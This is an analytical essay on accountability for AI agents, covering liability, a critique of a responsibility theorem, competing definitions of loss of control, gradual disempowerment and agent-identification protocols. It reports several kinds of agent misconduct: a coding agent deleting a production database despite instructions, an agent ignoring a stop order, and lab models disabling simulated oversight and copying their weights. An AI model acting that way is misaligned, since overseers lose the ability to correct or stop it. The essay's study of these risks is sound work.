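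Human agents also owe loyalty to their principal, but it is not obvious who the principal is in this case. The receptionist gave the instruction, the clinics pay for the service, and the software company controls the product. Kolt argues that loyalty to the user alone would be too narrow, because agents can harm third parties. The pet owners here are third parties, and nobody consulted them.

The analogy fails when it comes to controlling an agent. Principals reward human agents with bonuses and threaten them with fines or dismissal, but software has no salary to lose and is not, by default, motivated by money. Developers could try to build in such motives, but Kolt warns that this might create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. Incentives may also address the wrong problem. Human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often cause it through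 incompetence. A bonus would not have taught this agent that relatives can share an address. Monitoring is harder too, because an agent may act faster than anyone can follow, and a person who checked every step would lose the benefit of delegating.

Applying agency law naively could make matters worse, because a company could reduce its liability by supervising its software less. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt prefers to ask which parties could have prevented the harm and which have the resources to repair it. By that test, the software company should bear most of the cost of the lost records, since it could have made deletion reversible for all its customers at once. The clinics should probably bear some, because they chose the backup period, and the receptionist almost none. The shares of the model maker and the matching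 service are less clear, because they depend on what each knew about this use and could have changed.

Kolt also doubts whether liability should be limited to foreseeable harm, as it is when human principals are negligent, because the behaviour of AI agents is so hard to predict. The right standard of care is uncertain too. If courts held a specialised veterinary agent to a higher standard than a general one, wealthy developers might leave specialised agents to companies with less money to spend on safety.

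### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further than the philosophers and claim to prove mathematically that, beyond a certain level of autonomy, there is no acceptable way to divide responsibility among individuals. Earlier theorists had found similar limits in committees. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about procedures in which a group judges options by several criteria. If such a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility, one member must be dictating the decision.

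The newer theorem concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. It divides the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and requires four things:

- Only a party whose action affected the probability of the outcome can have a share.
- A party's share cannot be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that party did and knew.
- At least one party must have a share above some minimum.
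- The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when people and AI agents form a loop, each responding to the others. It uses two measures of an agent's autonomy, both running from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and epistemic autonomy is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two for each AI agent and call the lowest product in the loop Λ. They argue that for some outcomes, nobody in the loop can have foresight better than 1 − Λ, and nobody outside the loop affects those outcomes.

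If the loop has *n* members and none can have a share above 1 − Λ, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). The shares therefore cannot reach 100% when Λ is above 1 − 1/*n*, a limit that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three, the limit is about 0.667. At Λ = 0.7, each member could take at most 30%, which would leave at least 10% of the responsibility unassigned.

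At the clinics, the receptionist and the agent form a loop of two, with a limit of 0.5. If 30% of the agent's actions fell outside what the receptionist would approve and its beliefs were 80% independent, Λ would be 0.24, about half the limit. None of the paper's own examples exceeds the limit either. Λ is 0.175 for its hospital system and 0.621 for its trading system, both below their limit of 0.667, and its government office has no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga exceed the limit only when they make the trading agents more autonomous to describe a possible future system. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they say this confirms only that the model is internally consistent.

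The foresight condition is the weakest part. A drunk driver may have a one in a thousand chance of killing someone on a particular trip. Under this condition, the driver could bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility for a death, even with no AI involved. In ordinary morality, the driver is to blame for taking the risk. Likewise, if each of the five parties in the clinic case had thought a serious loss of records was 2% likely, together they could bear at most 10% of the responsibility, however little autonomy the agent had.

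The proof also relies on an invalid inference, that a party with little information about the agent's choices must give the outcome a low probability. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 90% of the time can be 90% sure of heads without knowing anything about the particular toss. Similarly, a company may be unable to predict any single deletion but nearly certain that an agent with broad permissions will eventually delete something important.

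The formula's treatment of people outside the loop is also doubtful. The clinics' managers were not in the loop on that Friday, but their decisions about permissions and backups affected the result. The formula also makes accountability easier as a loop grows, with a limit of 0.5 for two members and 0.9 for ten, because each new member can carry another share. Nissenbaum's problem of many hands suggests that accountability becomes harder as more people are involved.

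### Liability without foresight

Many institutions do not accept the theorem's conditions. Under strict liability, a party must pay for certain harms even if it took care, so its liability is not limited to the probability it assigned to the outcome. Employers often have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even ones the employer could not have predicted in detail. If a legislature made software companies strictly liable for data their agents destroy, the clinics would know whom to claim from, whatever the value of Λ.

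Joint and several liability does not meet the condition that shares add up to 100%. It lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several defendants, so two defendants can each be liable for 100%, though the victim collects only once. The defendants may then argue among themselves about who owes what. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this doctrine as a precedent for the distributed accountability they think highly autonomous systems will need. They also concede that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

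So even if its proof were repaired, the theorem would rule out only one way of dividing responsibility. Accountability would still be possible, because an actor can answer to a forum, in Bovens's sense, without anyone calculating each party's share. Strict liability has drawbacks. It can make a careful company pay as much as a careless one, and it determines who pays but not who deserves blame. The choice of liable party also matters, because a rule that made the approving employee answer for everything would also assign all the responsibility, but would make that employee a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

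Tibebu and Shemtaga say that audits and transparency cannot remove the impossibility while autonomy stays the same. But they note that tools that make an agent's beliefs easier to see reduce its epistemic autonomy, which can bring a system back below the limit. A log that the clinics read only after the deletion would not have that effect, though it would help them work out whom to claim from.

### Accounts from the agent itself

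The clinics might also question the agent itself. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to give their own accounts, and they draw on research that divides the process into three phases: information, questioning and judgment. An agent that expected such questions could decide in advance which information to keep. This one might have stored the matching service's list and its reason for trusting that list.

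The agent could plausibly do much of the work in the first two phases, though someone would need to check its account against the log because, as Kolt points out, the reasoning a language model writes down may not reflect how it reached a decision. The judgment phase is harder. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from research on public services: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. The agent could help to rebuild the records and could follow a new rule about relatives. It has no money to pay the pet owners, and it is unclear what punishing it would mean.

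Chan and colleagues hold that moral responsibility stays with people, and they also want to look beyond individuals to the economic incentives and company culture that shape what developers do. The two positions are compatible if the agent's account serves as evidence for the people who must answer for the harm, but they conflict if a company offers that account in place of its own.

The theorem illustrates how easily that can happen, since it allows software to hold shares. In the hospital example, the loop contains one physician and two AI systems. The physician can take at most 82.5% of the responsibility, so at least 17.5% must go to software, and Tibebu and Shemtaga count this arrangement as legitimate. If only people could hold shares, as Chan and colleagues' position implies, a loop with one person in it would fail whenever Λ exceeded zero.

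The view that people always remain responsible is hard to apply when nobody can find them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep running after its owner has died, or that its owner may hide behind anonymous shell companies. The person who launched the agent may still deserve the blame, but no forum can question them or impose consequences on them, whereas the clinics have a contract with a company they can identify.

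## Two meanings of losing human control

An agent that keeps running after its owner dies is out of control in the everyday sense, at least if nobody else can stop it. Researchers who study catastrophic risk use "loss of control" for an extreme version of this. Accountability researchers worry more about systems that an operator can stop at any time but whose decisions affected people cannot understand, contest or change. Evidence for one kind of loss is often not evidence for the other.

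Three invented cases show the difference:

- A city benefits agency lets an agent decide housing claims. After two years of updates, none of its staff can say why the agent pays one family and refuses another.
- A warehouse manager tells a purchasing agent to stop ordering. It carries on for forty minutes, until an engineer cancels its access to the suppliers.
- A freight company's agents run most of a region's deliveries, set the drivers' pay and lobby local politicians. They do exactly what the company's four owners want.

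### Losing the power to decide and object

Chan and colleagues describe two ways in which agents could weaken collective self-governance, a community's capacity to decide together how to govern itself. They call both collective disempowerment.

One meaning is that all humans lose power to AI systems. A government might hand over a whole function at once, such as setting taxes, or offices and companies might each delegate a little more without any of them seeing a risk large enough to worry about. Either way, people may then struggle to steer the system. They have to state an objective that captures what they want, and even a system trained on the right objective may behave differently in new conditions.

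To govern itself, a community also needs to understand the reasons for its decisions. Chan and colleagues cite the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argued for this in 2022 and calls it the publicity requirement. On this view, an authority that fails to meet the requirement loses legitimacy because people's consent to its power no longer has moral force.

The benefits agency fails this requirement even if every decision is correct. A family that loses its housing money cannot judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and the city council cannot tell whether the agent follows the policy the council voted for. The agency can still switch the agent off, but this gives it less control if it has let its caseworkers go, because nobody would be left to decide claims.

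In the other form of disempowerment, power becomes concentrated in a small group of people. Chan and colleagues borrow the term "coding elite" from Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade (2021), who apply it to the software developers, technology executives, investors and professors who control the software other people depend on. Agents could make this group more powerful. Large companies produce most of the large-scale results in machine learning, so they will probably deploy the most capable agents and profit most from them. Agents can also take over work that earlier software could not do, which extends their owners' influence.

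In this second form, people still control the machines. The freight company's owners have more control than before, while its drivers and the region's voters have less. To the drivers and voters, though, the two forms may look the same. A driver whose pay falls cannot tell whether an owner ordered the cut or the owners stopped checking the agents a year ago.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is a common name for the control people ought to keep. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where having a soldier press a button seemed too weak a safeguard. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that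 at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for the outcome.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. An airbag can meet both, because it inflates for the reason its engineers intended and they understand how it works. Approval is also not enough to meet both conditions. The receptionist who clicked yes to removing 2,140 client records did not understand what the agent was about to delete, so tracing the loss to that click would not satisfy the condition that requires understanding, and would make the receptionist a moral crumple zone.

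The benefits agency fails the tracing condition because nobody there understands how the agent decides. The purchasing agent fails the tracking condition for forty minutes because it does not respond to the manager's reason for stopping. The freight company is harder to judge. Its agents follow the owners' reasons perfectly, and every outcome traces back to four people who know what they are doing, so the company passes unless the drivers' and voters' reasons are also relevant. The two conditions are a good test of whether somebody is in charge, but they do not settle on their own whose reasons are relevant, so they are a poor test of whether the right people are in charge.

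### A system outside anyone's control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, defines loss of control in the catastrophic-risk sense. At least one general-purpose AI system must be operating "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be impossible or require extreme sacrifice. The freight company doesn't meet this definition because its owners have full control.

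On this account, such a loss requires three things together. A system must be able to undermine control, for instance by evading oversight, planning over long periods or copying itself. It must also tend to use that ability, either because somebody directed it to or because it acquired goals that nobody intended. And people must deploy it where it can do serious damage, which depends on how critical the setting is, what the system can access and what it is allowed to do. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

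The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The text on the website *AI Act Documents* defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under this definition, the loss need not be permanent, or even hard to reverse.

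Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the Code with the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which defined loss of control as having "no clear path to regaining control". They considered a coding agent that had deleted a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The case fits the Code's definition because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not fit the report's because people easily regained control. The 2026 report's definition also excludes the case, but it resolves an ambiguity that Stix and colleagues had identified by counting control as lost if people could regain it only at extreme cost.

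In practice, the Code probably covers less than its definition of loss of control suggests. The Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. One deleted database would not qualify, but a model that often ignored instructions from millions of users might.

Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and a "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They set the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. To develop the scale, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12, four of which ended in extinction, were concrete enough for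 them to estimate the economic damage.

Stix and colleagues wanted to plot severity against persistence, but they used the same dollar estimate for both, so their graph cannot show a harm that is mild at any one moment but permanent. A slow loss of self-government might be such a harm. They also left human disempowerment out of their study because of its "uncertain nature".

### The three cases compared

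| Case | Accountability meaning | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency cannot explain decisions | Yes: claimants and the council cannot contest them | No: the agency can switch the agent off | Unclear: staff can stop the agent but may be unable to direct it reliably |
| Purchasing agent ignores a stop instruction | Not by itself, but yes if nobody has to answer for the orders | No: an engineer regained control | Yes by the wording, though the case is too small to be a systemic risk |
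| Freight agents serve only the owners | Yes: power has gathered in a few hands | No: the owners control the agents | No: the Code mentions concentration of power separately |

The two meanings differ most clearly in who loses control and to whom. In the accountability meaning, particular people, such as claimants, workers or voters, lose control to an institution, a company or a system that no person really directs. In the catastrophic-risk meaning, everyone loses control to the AI system, including the company that built it. The purchasing agent would be an example if it had copied itself to servers that no engineer could find or shut down.

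Speed is not a very reliable way to tell the two meanings apart. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as models exert influence across social and economic decisions. Yet its *Q&A* (2026) still defines loss of control by whether a human operator can prevent or limit undesired outcomes. Loss of control in the other sense can happen quickly. For example, a benefits agency could replace its caseworkers with AI agents in a weekend.

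The two meanings also differ in whether people can undo the loss. A court, an election or a new law can often restore a right to reasons or break up a company's power, if people can still use those institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes in its definition of loss of control that regaining control is extremely hard or impossible.

The two meanings therefore require different evidence. For the accountability meaning, a researcher could ask officials to explain a sample of decisions, check whether appeals ever succeed, or find out who can overrule an agent. For the catastrophic-risk meaning, researchers mostly test whether models can escape control and whether they tend to try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight, and one in which a model copied to new servers what it had been told were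 its code and weights.

That report concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because agents failed at longer tasks. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and this reason is now much weaker because agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) still judged agents' abilities insufficient to cause a loss of control, but it cited the international report for that judgement. It also pointed to agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation, and called the assessment of such risks "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

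The *Singapore Consensus* covers cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it. The international report concentrates on the active kind and discusses over-reliance on AI elsewhere, as a risk to human autonomy. So safety researchers do not all define loss of control in the same way.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) connect the two meanings in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

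Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly, though less obviously, because these systems depend on people to function. When they wrote, consumer spending made up about 70% of US economic output, and the share paid for labour had stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI replaces most of that labour, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and a strike by people whose work AI can do would have little force.

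Competition makes this harder to resist, because a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose to one that lets its agents decide. Companies that gain from replacing people can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for the economy. In relative disempowerment, people may remain wealthy but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could plausibly end in human extinction.

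Like the process accountability researchers describe, this one consists of many separate decisions to delegate, but it ends in catastrophe. It also goes further than a shift of control to the coding elite, because the people who gain from that shift could lose control too. To keep up with competitors, the freight company's owners might stop checking their agents, until they still owned the company but no longer decided what it did.

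In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios are largely technologically deterministic. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed how societies used them. Jedlička also argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail by prompting depositors to withdraw their money.

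Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that economic pressure could weaken the political and cultural means of resisting it. That is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but not to fail. Jedlička shows only that the future could branch or reverse. The most convincing part of the gradual disempowerment argument is that people lose bargaining power when institutions stop needing their work. The claim that this would be irreversible everywhere is much weaker.

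### The case against fully autonomous agents

Another way to connect the two meanings is to put small and large losses of control on one scale. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems into five levels. At the first level, a model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses which tools to use and with what inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides whether to continue. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code.

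Mitchell and colleagues examined how the benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, change with an agent's level of autonomy. More autonomous agents can be more helpful and sometimes more efficient, but the risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people cede control. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can buy things easily, but it can also empty the account.

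Their most serious example is a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading towards North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that developers should build semi-autonomous ones instead.

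Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or compensate for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over a system that capable. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much control is enough.

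Their scale is also less precise than it looks. The highest level seems to cover any program that writes and runs code, including ordinary coding agents. Elsewhere they limit full autonomy to systems that can do so "beyond predefined constraints", so the constraints matter a lot. A coding agent confined to one computer without internet access may be safer than an agent with a fixed set of tools and control of a power grid.

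A larger problem for the accountability meaning is that when Mitchell and colleagues ask at each level whether the human or the system is in control, "human" means the user or developer. The hospital risk score that underestimated Black patients' needs only produced a number, so its operators had plenty of control while its patients had almost none. The claim that risk rises with the control people cede is therefore more useful for judging an operator's loss of control than the public's. The evidence consists of earlier research, product claims, industry surveys and news, so it shows which risks are plausible but not how often they occur.

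### What each side objects to

Accountability researchers can object that talk of AI escaping human control distracts from the people who deploy it. Chan and colleagues note that some researchers who study highly agentic systems have been criticized for relying on technical solutions and neglecting social structures. A benefits agency may be refusing valid claims today, whereas no AI system is known to have permanently escaped control. The Singapore AI Safety Institute partly accepts the point about human choices, since it says people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

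Catastrophic-risk researchers can reply that the accountability meaning is too broad, since officials refused claims without giving intelligible reasons long before AI. Stix and colleagues fear that loose definitions will lead to "crying wolf" and make people sceptical of the real danger. Catastrophic-risk researchers can add that explanations and appeals only help if somebody can make the system obey the result, and a court order would not stop an agent that no engineer could access.

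Both objections have some force, but neither shows that the other danger is small. Officials were opaque before AI, but that does not excuse an agency that is opaque now. A focus on present harms reveals little about what more capable agents will do.

### When the difference matters for policy

The choice of meaning affected the EU's Code. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts included violations of fundamental rights in the core definition of systemic risk, but the third draft moved them to a secondary category that applies only if a developer finds such a risk. Loss of control stayed in the core. Developers who follow the Code must always consider whether people could lose the ability to shut a model down, but they might never examine a case like the benefits agency's. The drafters reasoned that developers cannot know every use of a general-purpose model, so the companies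 that build on it should be responsible for those uses. This reasoning is sensible if the agency or its supplier can find out why the model refuses claims, but weaker if neither can.

Different dangers also need different preparations. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend stronger safety cultures and systems designed to be secure from the start. A family that needs an explanation and an appeal would get little help from such emergency plans, and giving people a right to an explanation would not contain an agent that was copying itself.

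The two aims sometimes conflict. Better methods for making agents obey their operators reduce the chance that a system escapes everyone's control, but they also give the freight company's owners a more reliable tool. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Constraining the owners would require other measures, such as the democratic control over data that Chan and colleagues suggest.

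Other proposals would help with both dangers. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping systems above a certain level of agency out of sectors such as energy, health care and criminal justice. That might protect both a patient's ability to contest a decision and an operator's ability to shut a system down.

The disagreement over the purchasing agent is mostly about whether to call the episode a loss of control or a malfunction. Either way, the engineer needs to be able to cut off the agent's access. Stix and colleagues would give the agent only the permissions it needs, and Mitchell and colleagues would want a reliable way to override it. An accountability researcher would probably agree with both and add that somebody must answer for the forty minutes of unwanted orders.

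## Proposals to identify agents

Suppliers who receive forty minutes of unwanted orders need to know that an agent placed them, and preferably whose agent it was, before anyone can be held responsible. They may see only what looks like a customer's browser, because most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default that they are AI. Researchers have therefore proposed agent identifiers, which are marks on an agent's output or requests that show that an agent is involved, or which one.

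### Three design decisions and the agent card

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues first consider which outputs should carry an identifier. The answer depends partly on the output's format. A request to a website can carry an extra line in its header, the part of a web message that describes the rest, but an image needs a watermark, which a hostile user may easily remove. The answer also depends on how important the output is. A purchase might need an identifier while a search for opening hours does not, and a request for computing power might need one only above a certain amount.

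Designers also have to decide who can see the identifier. For a bank transfer, that could be the bank, the recipient, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or all three. Other agents may also need to see it for anyone to notice problems that arise between agents.

The last decision is how specific the identifier should be. It may show only that an agent was involved, which is enough for a person who wants to know whether they are talking to software. A unique identifier lets an investigator connect a complaint to one agent and the people behind it, but it is harder to build because someone has to prevent forgery. One system can combine these options. For example, a purchasing agent could put a unique number on every order, visible only to the supplier and the deployer, and label its emails "sent by an AI agent".

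An identifier becomes more useful when it leads to an agent card. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest three kinds of information for the card:

- **The underlying system:** its test results, its past incidents and the components its developers used.
- **This particular agent:** its tools, permissions and goals, and whether a person or another agent started it.
- **The parties behind it:** the user, the developers and the company that supplies the computing power.

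If the purchasing agent's card lists a limit of €5,000 a week and a manager's name, a supplier who receives an order for €40,000 has a reason to call the manager before shipping. A regulator who hears of a scam could match the identifier on the payments to a card and ask the deployer to investigate. A fuller card takes more work to produce and reveals more about the user, so Chan, Ezell and colleagues would ask for more detail only where the activity is riskier.

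*AICID* (2026) describes a prototype of a small public register that gives each AI contributor to scientific research a permanent number and a profile page. The page lists the agent's name and type, its base model and version, its human operator, and the papers or datasets it worked on. The prototype runs on light web software, so it was apparently easy to build. But anyone can copy a number from a public page, so a register also needs a way to check that the number belongs to the agent presenting it.

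### Identifying one agent among many

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of forgery. It proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, which is roughly one chat session, instead of one ID to the whole product. Two sessions with the same product can behave very differently if their users give different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The IDs are modeled on aircraft tail numbers. A tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747, for example, and can be used to find its maintenance records.

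The identifier would have two parts, one shared by every instance of the system and one unique to each instance. Chan, Kolt and colleagues tentatively suggest that deployers link the identifier to the system's documentation, a database of the system's incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it.

Those links would help investigators trace sub-agents. For example, a user might tell an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent might create sub-agents, perhaps through several deployers. If the telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its calls, the police can follow the IDs back to the original agent and, with the deployer's records, to the user. Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose a deployer that doesn't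 issue IDs, or break the link by copying the instructions into a new session by hand.

An attacker can cheat such a system by altering an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing an ID and attributing it to a trusted deployer, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing technology can defend against all three. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, a deployer's digital signature exposes invented IDs, and a cryptographic link between the ID and each output makes it difficult to use a genuine ID for a different agent.

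A genuine ID does not guarantee that the information linked to it is accurate. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, so an ID for one of those versions could have led to outdated documentation.

### Connecting an agent to a person and a permission

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identifiers as one part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agents. It compares these systems to traffic lights, which make roads safer without changing the drivers. In this scheme, an agent's ID contains a set of certificates and a link to a legal identity.

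Linking an agent to a person or company involves confirming who they are and then tying that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a registry ties a number plate to a driver. The name does not have to be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

With a certificate, somebody vouches for a claim, for example that an agent deletes sensitive data after use. The certificate's value depends on who vouches for the claim. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

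A name and a certificate still do not show that the person gave permission for a particular action. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose to add that proof by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one service with an account from another, or let a calendar app read an airline itinerary. For the trip to Lisbon, the process would go like this:

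1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token, a signed digital statement about the user.
2. The user registers the agent, perhaps automatically, and the agent receives its own token with an identifier and, if useful, its known limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both of the others and sets out what the agent may do and until when.
4. The travel site checks that the tokens are genuine and belong together, and then decides whether to accept the booking.

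The permissions must be rules that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues think that instructions in everyday language are too ambiguous for this, because "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into formal rules, which the user then checks. Rules about resources, such as which accounts or websites an agent may use, are easier to write than rules about tasks. Software could enforce "only this travel site, at most €900, until Friday" but not "no unreasonable connections". An agent could therefore stay within its permission and still buy an €850 ticket for the wrong week.

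The user could ask the agent to seek approval for anything unusual, but South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who see too many requests approve them without reading them. Approval also didn't help in the case of the veterinary receptionist, who had only one request to approve.

Permission is harder to trace through longer chains of delegation. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes in a single step from one program to one service. If the booking agent passes the hotel search to another agent, which passes the payment to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the permission back to the traveller. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes an extension that would record such chains, but it is one person's proposal, not an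 established standard.

### A signed booking request

Work on identifying web traffic is further along. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which issues many of the internet's technical standards, has approved a method for signing parts of a web request. *RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny) describes the method as a general tool that is only part of a full security system. In May 2025, Meunier (2025) announced early drafts that applied it to bots. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, which an IETF working group has adopted as a draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, and Major works at Google.

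The method uses a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key and keeps it secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Suppose a company called Tern runs the agent that books the trip to Lisbon. Tern publishes its public key at a fixed place on its own website. At 10:00 the agent is ready to buy the ticket, and Tern's software puts together a short text with these parts:

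- the travel site's domain name
- the web address at which Tern publishes its keys
- the time of signing, 10:00, and an expiry time, say 10:05
- a fingerprint of the key, so that the site can find the right one
- a tag that marks the signature as one for identifying bots

The software signs this text with the private key. It then adds three headers to the request: the signature, the list of signed parts and Tern's address.

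The travel site looks up the address and fetches Tern's public keys over an encrypted connection, unless it has a recent copy. It picks the key that matches the fingerprint, rebuilds the same text from the request it received, and checks the signature against it. If somebody had changed the domain name or the expiry time, the two texts would differ and the check would fail. If the site cannot reach Tern's keys, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as unverified, rather than as genuine or forged.

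This minimal signature does not cover the booking form. Until 10:05, anyone who copied the request in transit, for instance at an intermediary server, could attach the signature to another request to the same site. They could also change the departure date from 12 March to 19 March without invalidating the signature. To prevent that, Tern can also sign a digest of the form, a short code that changes when the form changes. Meunier and Major do not require a digest, because most automated traffic only reads pages, but a company whose agents buy things should include one. The 24-hour maximum lifetime they recommend for a signature is also long for a purchase.

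Even with a digest, someone could resend an exact copy of the request unless the site rejects duplicates. Patton (2025), who also works at Cloudflare, told an IETF mailing list that the method might not be secure enough for identifying bots, and asked for comments on a way to tie each signature to one encrypted connection.

If everything checks out, the travel company knows that somebody with one of Tern's published keys signed those parts of the request. It knows little else, as a comparison with South and colleagues' proposal shows:

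| What the travel company wants to know | Signed request | Signed request with a delegation token |
|---|---|---|
| Which service is this? | The one that publishes keys at Tern's address | The same, and which of its agents |
| Who is the user? | Unknown | An account at an identity provider |
| What was the instruction? | Unknown | A summary, if the user included one |
| May the agent spend €850? | Unknown | Yes, if the signed limit allows it |
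| Did the user want this week? | Unknown | Only if the permission included the dates |

The gaps in the middle column are deliberate. Meunier and Major leave users, permissions and delegation out of their protocol, and they advise against keys that belong to one person because others could use them for tracking. The resulting identification is more specific than "an agent" but less specific than the single-session ID that Chan, Kolt and colleagues wanted. It also doesn't show that Tern is honest, and a company with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again under a new one.

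If the traveller later complains about the wrong week, the travel company could use the signed form to show which dates Tern's software sent. Only Tern's own records could show whether the traveller mistyped the dates or the agent chose them.

### What was in use by late 2026

Request signing was in some use by September 2026. The extent is unclear, but most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major list software that signs requests, including a Chrome extension and tools for web scrapers, and software that checks the signatures on Cloudflare's platform and on the Apache and Caddy web servers. They also mention deployments that still use an older form of the header, so at least some operators had adopted the protocol before it was finished.

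A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a file in which a bot's operator states its identity, its purpose, how many requests to expect and its keys. By June 2026 a revised version had borrowed most of its vocabulary from OAuth. The file is the closest thing on the web to an agent card, but it is meant for website operators deciding whether to let a bot in. A person harmed by an agent would want to know about its past incidents and who instructed it.

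The usual tools for payments and company accounts were still designed for people. *AI Identity* names OAuth, OpenID Connect and the login standard SAML as the dominant ones. A company that applies OAuth to agents unchanged has two poor choices. It can let the agent use an employee's login, which makes the two indistinguishable in the records, or it can give the agent a permanent key with very broad access. One partial solution is a digital vault that keeps the real passwords and gives the agent only references to them. South and colleagues similarly advise storing a card with the booking service, which would enforce a spending limit, instead of typing the card number into the agent's instructions.

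The *2026 Singapore Consensus* still lists standardising protocols for agents as a key challenge. It also describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

### Agents that pass as people or run at home

All these schemes work best with operators who want sites to recognise them. An agent that uses an ordinary browser can leave out the identifier and click through a site as a person would. This practice is at issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Perplexity's browser agent. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence of evasion, because people's browsers and older programs do not sign their requests either.

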